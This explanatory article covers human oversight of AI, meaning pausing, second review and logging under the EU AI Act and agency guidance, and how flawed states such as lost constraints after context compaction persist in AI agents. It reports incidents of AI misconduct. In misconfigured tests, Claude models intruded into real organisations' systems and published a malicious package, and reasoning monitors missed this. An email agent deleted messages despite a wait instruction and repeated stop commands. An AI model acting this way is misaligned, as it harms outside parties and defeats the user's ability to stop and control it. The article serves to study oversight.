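# Pausing, second reviewers and decision records: human oversight of AI when the system's state is already flawed

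## Human oversight and its three common tools

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the arrangements that let people monitor, intervene in or overrule an AI system while it is in use. Laws, official guidance and company policies commonly rely on three tools: stopping the system, having a second person check its result before anyone acts on it, and having the system record what it did. All three are older than AI and come from factories, banks and bookkeeping. Legislators and security agencies have now written them into rules for software that scores loan applicants, searches for faces in video footage or runs office tasks by itself. How well the tools work depends partly on the state of the system when a person steps in. By then, the system may already be relying on a wrong record, missing an instruction or working from false assumptions about its surroundings.

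### AI systems and AI agents

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce an output. The output may be a prediction, text, a recommendation or a decision that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Credit-scoring programs and chatbots both qualify. The *Article 12* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the law, reproduces the definition.

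An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, lists external tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows as the parts that surround the model. A person might ask an agent to minimise a server's downtime and let it choose the steps. Some agents also start further agents to handle parts of the job. One human instruction can therefore lead to a long series of actions that no person has seen in advance.

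### Approving decisions and watching over them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller working definition of oversight. It treats oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign and train named people. Those people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law indicates a need. Interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the system. Intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act. Gaube and colleagues measure success by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a stricter test than checking that someone monitored the system.

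Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes three degrees of human involvement in its guide to the AI Act. Human participation, often called "human in the loop", means that people can intervene in every decision the system makes. AESIA considers this impossible or undesirable in many cases. Human control means that people monitor the system and can step in. Human command means that people decide whether, when and how to use the system.

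An insulin pump, one of AESIA's examples, illustrates the difference. A doctor could confirm every dose before the pump delivers it, which would give the pump an approval gate, a point at which a system must wait until a person permits its next action. Alternatively, the pump could deliver doses by itself while the doctor follows the readings and interrupts if they look wrong. The clinic decides which patients should have such a pump. Approval gives a person the chance to prevent each error, but it takes time and attention. Monitoring takes less of both per decision, but it works only if the person notices the problem soon enough, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

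AESIA also describes how the pump might fail. A physical fault could produce a false blood reading, leading the system to propose an unsuitable dose, which the patient injects without a doctor's review. AESIA concludes that nobody should delegate medical control entirely to a system that can err. Because the reading itself is false, a reviewing doctor would have to doubt it to catch the error.

The word "oversight" has more than one meaning. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failure, and "oversight" for governance and review after the event, which mostly detect and remedy failures. In their terms, a stop button is control, while the later study of a log is oversight. The AI Act uses "human oversight" in the wider and more common sense, which includes monitoring,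 overriding and stopping. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an alarm prevents nothing unless someone can also halt or correct the system. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person "in the loop" whose only job is to approve a decision that a computer has in effect already made gives an automated process little more than the appearance of human judgment.

### Where the three tools come from

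Stopping an AI system is modelled on the emergency stop on machinery. A conveyor belt or a bench saw has a large red button within reach of the people who work there, and European machinery law requires such a device on most machines. The button is meant to halt harm that has begun or is about to begin. It is valuable largely because people can use it without knowing what went wrong. But cutting the power is not always safe. For example, a crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load when it loses power. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the halted system causes no further harm.

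Pausing an AI system here means halting one that is already in use. Proposed moratoriums on developing more powerful AI are also called "pauses", but they concern the pace of research and industry.

The second check comes from banking, where it is called the four-eyes principle, after the German *Vier-Augen-Prinzip*. One clerk enters a large transfer, and a colleague has to release it before the money moves. European law applied the same idea to bank management in 1977, when the First Banking Directive made it a condition of a bank's licence that at least two people effectively direct its business. The aim is to catch errors and fraud before they take effect, since one person's mistake goes through only if another person misses it too. A second-reviewer rule applies the principle to AI by requiring two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

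Record-keeping follows the model of the audit trail in accounting. An auditor who doubts a figure in a company's annual accounts can trace it to the ledger, then to the journal of daily transactions, and finally to an invoice or receipt. Luca Pacioli described a system of cross-referenced account books in a treatise of 1494, though the method is older. Such a trail lets people explain a result and assign responsibility for it. The counterpart for AI is a decision record, which stores what a system received, did and decided, and who approved it. A record is useful only when someone reads it, usually after the event, so it does not stop anything by itself.

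### How the EU AI Act writes them into law

The Act's duties on oversight and logs apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems used for hiring, education, credit, policing and biometrics, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

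*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text as of 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards, such as rules on data quality and accuracy. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

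Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The wording allows for a software command or an organisational procedure instead of a physical button. Article 14 leaves providers and those who write technical standards to decide what counts as a safe state. For a machine tool, this may mean that the blade has stopped. A safe state is harder to define for a system that ranks job applicants or is halfway through a series of database changes.

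Article 14(5) requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares faces or other bodily features with a database to find out who somebody is. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical reach. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for hiring, credit or medical systems.

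Three further articles deal with records. Under Article 12, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives it, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, follow its performance after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation. Only for remote biometric identification does the article fix a minimum content:

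- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item identifies who confirmed an identification, which connects the log to the second-reviewer rule. For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which events are relevant. Article 12 does not expressly require the reasons for a decision to be recorded. Article 19, in the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

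Deployers have the same minimum period under Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties that connect the records with the power to stop. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, support them, and monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that its use presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend that use. Stricter rules apply when police search recorded material for a particular suspect. They need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, in most cases beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. Police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, whether or not the two-person check applies.

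There is no settled way for a company to prove that its oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether the overseers have been trained. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure how often they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. A checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it with oversight that does not work. Measuring overseers' performance gives better evidence but is expensive, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

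The lack of finished technical standards is also the main reason these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, industry and member states objected that companies had no agreed benchmarks for showing compliance, and the EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, Cooley notes, companies can keep selling new units of a model already lawfully on the market without new obligations, provided its design stays materially unchanged. The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk rules, so emergency stops for AI in machines will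 remain mainly a matter for machinery law, which has long covered them.

### Similar demands outside the EU

Langer and colleagues also mention rules on human involvement in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, which are less specific than the EU's. For AI agents, the most detailed official statement from several governments is the guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency and one of the co-authors, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance is not binding. Its starting point is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

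The six agencies recommend human control points throughout an agent's work. People should be able to watch and interrupt a task while it runs, and an agent in an uncertain situation should stop by default and refer the matter to a human reviewer. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, should wait for a person's approval. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. IMDA, the authority responsible for Singapore's digital economy, also recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with regular audits of the human oversight.

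The agencies differ from the European model on second review. They accept approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and they add a human approver when the stakes are high. Article 14(5) requires both reviewers of a biometric match to be human.

The agencies advise keeping records of the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved and its exchanges with other agents. Agents should have no write access to these logs, and a person should review any request to delete one before it is carried out. The agencies concede that such records can be hard to use, because long chains of reasoning fill them with repetitive and loosely structured data. They also ask that tasks be reversible once finished, and advise developers to build in a rollback mechanism so that operators can return a misbehaving system to an earlier version known to work.

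## What a flawed system state is

Returning a system to an earlier version helps only if that version was sound, so operators need a way to tell whether it was. Engineers of dependable computers have worked on the vocabulary for this since 1980, when a joint committee on fault-tolerant computing took up the basic terms. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

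### Fault, error and failure

A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. The system's total state consists of its computation, communication, stored information, interconnections and physical condition. An error is the part of that state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators take to be the cause.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an automated system to check claimants' incomes against a limit. One claimant earns 1,200 a month, but the system stores the amount as weekly pay. It multiplies by 52 instead of 12 and calculates her yearly income as 62,400 instead of 14,400. The limit for her benefit lies between the two figures, so the system sends her an order to repay what she has received. The fault is whatever put the wrong pay period into her record, perhaps a clerk who picked the wrong entry from a menu or an import program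 that treats a blank field as "weekly". The error is the word "weekly" in the record. The system then does all the arithmetic correctly, and the failure occurs when it sends the order.

One error usually produces others, a process Avižienis and colleagues call propagation. The false pay period leads to a false yearly income, which leads to a false debt. If the agency then passes the debt to a collection office, the failure of the agency's system becomes an external fault for the collection software. That software receives the amount of the debt and may hold no information about pay.

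A fault can lie dormant for a long time. An import program that mishandles blank fields does no damage until the first blank field arrives. An error can also remain latent, meaning that it is present but no message or alarm has revealed it. Many errors never cause a failure. Some systems catch them through redundancy, such as a comparison with the tax office's figures. In other cases the system never uses the false item, or it overwrites it before using it, as when the employer's next report replaces the entry before the yearly income check.

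### Defining the terms

A system's state here means everything its next action depends on, including its data, model, working text, stored memory and plan, and the outside records it relies on. This is broader than the "total state" defined by Avižienis and colleagues, who treat outside information sources as part of a system's environment. The broader definition suits AI agents because their next step may depend on a web page or another agency's register as much as on anything in their own storage. The state also includes permissions, since an agent's next action may depend on which approvals are in force.

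A flawed state is a system state in which some part is false, missing or unauthorised and can lead to harm. This is close to what engineers call an "error", but *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding bugs, calls that term tricky because people also use it for faults, failures and human mistakes. Some authors use "invalid state" instead, which can suggest that the data must break a formal rule.

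The word "weekly" in the claimant's record is false. If she had written to report a drop in her pay and the letter never reached the system, the state would be missing information it needed. An item is unauthorised if nobody entitled to do so put it in the state or approved it for that use. Examples are an instruction hidden in a web page that an agent treats as its user's request, or an approval for one payment that an agent applies to another. An unauthorised item may be accurate, so a test for falsity alone would be too narrow.

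The condition that the flaw "can lead to harm" excludes trivial mistakes, such as a misspelt middle name that affects no decision, but it doesn't require that harm has occurred. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, similarly defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is therefore a hazard even when the wind carries it away from people.

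In the handbook, a hazard is a condition of a whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together, whereas a flawed state can be a single wrong word. A flawed state is closer to what the handbook calls a process model, the information about the world on which a controller bases its commands. Even an autopilot in perfect working order may issue a dangerous command because its process model has the aircraft descending when it is climbing.

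### Wrong outputs, bad rules and harms

A flawed state is easy to confuse with its results or with defects in the rules the system applies, but each needs a different repair.

| | In the benefits example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed state | The record gives monthly pay as weekly pay | Correct the record and the figures calculated from it |
| Wrong output | The system orders the claimant to repay | Withdraw the order |
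| Harm | She pays money she does not owe, or falls into debt | Refund her and make good other losses |
| Bad rule | None: the income limit may be quite reasonable | Change the rule, where there is a bad one |

If the agency withdraws the order but doesn't correct the record, the next income check will produce the same order again. Even with the record corrected, the claimant is still out of pocket until the agency issues a refund.

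A wrong output can also come from a sound state. A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so it may occasionally miscopy a figure from correct text. A second attempt will probably give the right figure, whereas the benefits system will return 62,400 every time until somebody corrects the record. But if an agent keeps the miscopied figure and uses it in later steps, the error has become part of the state.

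### Where the flaw can sit

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide an agent's state into four stores: the text in front of the model, the full history of the current run, the memory that lasts between runs, and the environment the agent acts on. They leave out the trained model because they focus on the code that runs between calls to it. The model also has to count as part of the state for human oversight, because people may need to correct or replace it. The data a system receives and the plan it follows also deserve separate treatment, since people check them in different ways.

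Input data may already be false when a system receives it. Agents that run computer networks rely on telemetry, the measurements that servers and other equipment send about their own condition. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which manipulated telemetry could steer such agents. The claimant's pay period is also a flaw in input data, though an accidental one.

A trained model is a large set of numbers adjusted to fit examples. If a bank's old files list some repaid loans as defaults, a credit-scoring model trained on those files may underrate similar borrowers even after the bank corrects the files. Such a flaw is hard to locate because nobody can check the model's individual numbers against the facts. One forecast that seems wrong doesn't prove the flaw exists either, since a borrower whose default risk the model correctly puts at 5% may still default.

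The working text consists of the instructions, retrieved documents and results of recent actions that a language model uses to produce its next step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, lists "insufficient context" among the causes, which means the model's input lacks information essential to the decision. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that scrolls through a list of software contributors to compare how many changes each has made. The history grows too long for the model's input, the earlier counts drop out, and the agent has to compare the contributors without them. Context compaction, which replaces a long working text with a shorter summary, can also remove an instruction.

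Stored memory carries information between sessions. It can become flawed when software merges older notes and keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, "an unconfirmed email gives this as the supplier's new account" might become "this is the supplier's new account". Shah and Kathrotia report that this kind of loss occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that the loss had caused.

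A plan can be flawed even when every step in it is possible and permitted. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has a category for logical errors, such as missing prerequisites and false assumptions about what depends on what. An agent asked to move a company's files to a new server might plan to delete the old copies before checking the new ones. The system's state is then flawed because the plan lacks a necessary step, even though the files are still intact.

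Finally, the flaw may lie in records that the system's operator does not control. Suppose police software compares a face from video footage with a reference database and finds the right photograph, but another agency has filed that photograph under the wrong name. The software then misidentifies the person even though it matched the images correctly.

### Hard cases

A system sometimes makes the right decision from a false record. Suppose the claimant applies for a second benefit with an income limit of 12,000. Her real income of 14,400 and the false figure of 62,400 are both over the limit, so the system correctly refuses her. Its state is still flawed, and if the agency later raises the limit to 15,000, the system will refuse her even though she qualifies.

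Software testers call it coincidental correctness when a program enters a wrong state but still gives the correct output. A bug shows in the output only if the program reaches the faulty code, its state becomes wrong as a result, and the wrong state affects the output. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) measured how often the last step fails to happen. For each of 395 real bugs in Java programs, they inserted a check that recorded when a test put the program into a wrong state. Tests that did so and still gave the correct output outnumbered failing tests by about 38 to 1. The ratio comes from the test suites of a few Java libraries and can't be carried over to AI systems, but it does show that one correct output can reveal very little about the state behind it.

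A flawed state can go unnoticed because information is lost between state and output. Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate this loss with a ratio that other researchers had proposed, the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. Code that turns five possible inputs into two possible outputs has a ratio of 2.5, so different inputs must often share an output, and a wrong input can give the same output as the right one. An income test that takes incomes from 0 to 99,999 in whole units and answers only "eligible" or "not eligible" loses far more information, with a ratio of 50,000. Most mistakes about income don't change the answer, because they don't cross the eligibility limit.

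*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) defines the condition formally. Let *s* be the state of the faulty program at the point of the fault, and *s′* the state the repaired program would have there. An error exists if *s* ≠ *s′*, and it has failed to reach the output if both programs still produce the same result, *out* = *out′*. Sometimes the two states become equal again, as when the employer's next report overwrites the false pay period and no other copy of it, or figure calculated from it, survives. The state is then no longer flawed. Researchers who study old bugs can compare the faulty program with the repaired one, but a benefits agency has no such reference copy and must check its records against the actual circumstances they describe.

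This is also why a state can satisfy every formal rule and still be false. The claimant's pay is a positive number, "weekly" is one of the permitted pay periods, and the yearly figure is exactly 52 times the weekly one. In data management, an entry is valid if it has the right format, type and range, and accurate if it agrees with the facts. Her record is valid but inaccurate, so a program that checks only the form of the entries will accept it every time.

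A system's state can become flawed when a correct record goes out of date. Suppose the agency had correctly stored the claimant's pay as 1,200 a month, and her employer cut her hours in March. The entry is still true for February, but the state is flawed once the system treats it as her current pay. Whether a record is out of date therefore depends on its use as well as its age. A date of birth, for example, stays correct however long ago it was recorded.

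Plans go out of date in the same way. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, a proposed set of tests for robots, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe how a robot's local conditions can drift from the assumptions behind its plan, for instance when sensors become less reliable or a capability the plan needs is no longer available. One of their measures counts how often a robot carries on when it should not. They also warn that task success is a poor guide, since a robot may finish its job while its condition degrades unnoticed.

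The definition does not cover an accurate record under an unjust rule. For example, the agency may have the claimant's income right, but a rule orders repayment from anyone who returns a form one day late, including people who were in hospital. The system applies the rule as written and the claimant suffers. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, because the service matches its specification but is still unacceptable. They concede that such failures can be disputable and that people may recognise them only from the consequences. Correcting the data will not help, so whoever made the rule has to change it.

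The boundary is less clear when the rule is part of the stored data. If the agency adopts an income limit of 20,000 and an employee enters 2,000, the state is flawed because the stored limit is not the one the agency adopted. A rule can also generate false data. For example, a rule that spreads yearly earnings evenly over twelve months will record pay for months in which a claimant had no work. If the system treats those entries as real monthly earnings, the agency has to repair both the rule (the fault) and the entries (the error).

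### A false premise shared by people and system

In the benefits example, the claimant, who is outside the system, knows what she earns and can show her payslips. In four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2026, however, the people responsible for the system had the same false information as the system. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three of them in July, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the fourth in September.

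All four occurred in security tests that an outside firm, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. In each, a Claude model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Over seven test runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

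The misconfiguration was the fault. It made the statement about internet access in the models' working text false, and that false statement was the error. The *STPA Handbook* calls a human controller's picture of a system a "mental model", and the staff's mental model contained the same mistake as the models' instructions. An employee who had checked the instructions against the test's intended design would have found that they agreed. The evidence that the instructions were wrong was in the network itself and in the transcripts of what the models had encountered there. Anthropic found the first three incidents when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models.

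An automated check can adopt the same premise. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the malicious package case because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors accepted that description.

The false premise explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's first account treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but the September assessment also found that the models had discounted evidence and acted recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. Researchers reran parts of the malicious package transcript with altered information to test how much the premise mattered. Hints that the internet was real made little difference to the model's actions. When the researchers added a line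 stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

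## How flawed states persist and spread in AI agents

A language model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the software around it, called the harness, resends the working text before every action. In Anthropic's security tests, the false statement about internet access therefore reached the models at every step. The harness also adds whatever the model writes to the text it sends next. A flaw can persist because later steps build on it, and because the harness may copy it into a summary, a long-term memory or a file that other agents read. Instructions can also be lost in this copying.

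### Self-conditioning

A wrong figure causes further errors when later steps calculate with it. It can also make new, unrelated mistakes more likely, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They measured this effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

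All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, half of its runs are still free of errors after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 69 steps for *p* = 0.99. For half of the runs to be free of errors after only 15 steps, *p* would have to be about 0.955, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn, so the models were getting worse as the runs went on.

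Either the growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers in the history with wrong ones and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the previous total was 45 when it should have been 40, and the next word was worth 10, 55 was a correct answer. An old error therefore didn't count twice, and any fall in accuracy came from new errors.

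Smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1 even with a fully correct history, so length matters. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect with a correct history but still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train language models largely to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

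The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. A year later, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cited this as the current result for the task.

Most current models reason in this way, so the narrow form of self-conditioning may be largely a problem of older models. But errors in the text still affect newer models on harder tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions to problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. Performance dropped by 10–20%, even when the models went through an explicit checking step first, and the new solutions resembled the faulty drafts. The strongest models lost less accuracy than small open ones, but still lost some.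 *Pigeonholing* (2026) also found that a model's initial confidence in an answer did little to protect it against misleading earlier turns.

Mistakes in the running-total task are also unusually easy to correct, because the word list and all the earlier words remain in view and a reasoning model can recalculate everything. An agent can't recheck an early conclusion this way if it has closed the web page or lost the email the conclusion was based on. Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three sets of agent tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to decide case by case whether a repeated mistake had caused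 the next one.

### Retrying after a failure

When an agent fails at a task and tries again, the failed attempt usually stays in its working text. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the effect with two per-step error rates, one for first attempts and a higher one for attempts that follow a failure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, agents solved 81.2% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with the 98.6% expected if the attempts had been independent. Fitting the model to the data gives a per-step error rate 7.1 times higher after a failure. However, some of the gap may arise simply because tasks an agent fails once are harder on average than the rest.

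Yang's remedy is to clear the failed attempt from the text before retrying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six very small models and found that clearing the attempt increased exact repetition of the failed command to 2.6 times the usual rate without changing how often the models succeeded. Deleting the attempt restores the text that produced the mistake, and a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same mistake again. Leaving the attempt in place also made repetition more likely. Among four candidate commands, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the command and its error message were in the text. Gumaan attributes 83% of this effect to the command's wording being in the text, regardless of what the error message contained. Replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed most of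 the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the command did not help. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

Cleaning an agent's history can also leave the agent worse informed. If an agent moves a file to the wrong folder and someone deletes that step from its history, the file is still in the wrong folder, but the agent has no record of how it got there. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of an action from its lasting effect and reports harm in this situation. A repair therefore has to cover both the agent's history and whatever the agent has already changed.

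### How an agent lost the instruction to wait

An agent's working text grows with every file, email and search result it reads. When the text nears the model's maximum input length, the harness has a model write a summary to replace it, a step called context compaction. The summary usually preserves the goal and progress because the agent needs them to continue. The agent can continue without a rule about what to leave alone, so the summary may omit it.

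In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a computer at home and had connected to her email. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began running commands to delete old emails in bulk (Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

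Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it from her phone not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about deleting everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list". She stopped it by running to the computer. Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in Fortune (2026), spoke of the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

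Yue's own explanation was that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. That would explain why the agent stopped waiting for her, but it is less clear why it moved from suggesting deletions to making them. Another user suspected standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had removed every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one and had not worked that part out.

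### Controlled tests of compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave an agent an inbox and tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. When the working text exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it. The agent then received a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

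Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept it (8%). Losing the instruction did no visible harm in most of the 75 sessions, so an operator who watched only a few might have noticed nothing.

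Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The number may not have fallen further because a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary had turned the request to suggest deletions into a job of deleting promotional and spam emails. The user's reminder then conflicted with a false account of the original request. This may also answer the question Yue left open, although it can't show what happened in her inbox.

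Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 kinds of user constraint into long chats, tool-based tasks and research sessions, and checked whether each one survived summarisation. The summaries kept 17% on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summariser in the test, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Length made a large difference. In tool-based tasks, the better summarisers kept about 90% of constraints when the text was only 10,000 tokens long. The researchers had built many of the long texts from unrelated conversations, an average of 128 for each chat, so an isolated remark at the start was easy to lose. They therefore also tested 126 constraints that already existed in real software tasks, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of those.

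Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested rules that an employer might set, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Each test stated a rule, added routine work until the harness compacted the text into a summary, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. Seven models from different developers never broke a rule while the original text was still in context, but after one compaction they broke the rules in 30% of runs. On five of the models, Chen also checked whether the summary had kept the rule. These models never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped it, close to the 37% in the inbox experiment. Every run ended in a forbidden request and the summaries were deliberately short, so 30% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules at work.

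Text length alone did not cause the violations. One of the models, GLM-5.1, obeyed the rules in a long text that nobody had compacted, broke them in 60% of runs when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and obeyed them again when Chen put it back. Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
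|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of runs with a violation. GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries but broke the rules in about half of the runs when it worked from another model's. Testing only the model that acts could therefore miss this weakness. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow general safety rules without being told, but they have no such training to fall back on for an instruction like Yue's.

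### Longer tasks and stronger models

Wang and Chen used purpose-built tasks and mostly smaller or cheaper models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that take hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program that it could run without seeing the source code. It was not allowed to copy the existing program or use the internet, and it had to write an original one.

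On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules, and the tenth was missing about two. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Rules were lost even though the harness explicitly prompted for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.5 rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models may do better still, but the wide gap between two models from the same period suggests that progress alone doesn't solve the problem.

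Task scores showed little of this, so a company that judged its agent by finished work would see no decline. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well when the harness compacted their text early and often as when it hardly compacted it at all. The models could recover their progress by rereading the files they had written, but the rules existed only in the text that compaction replaced.

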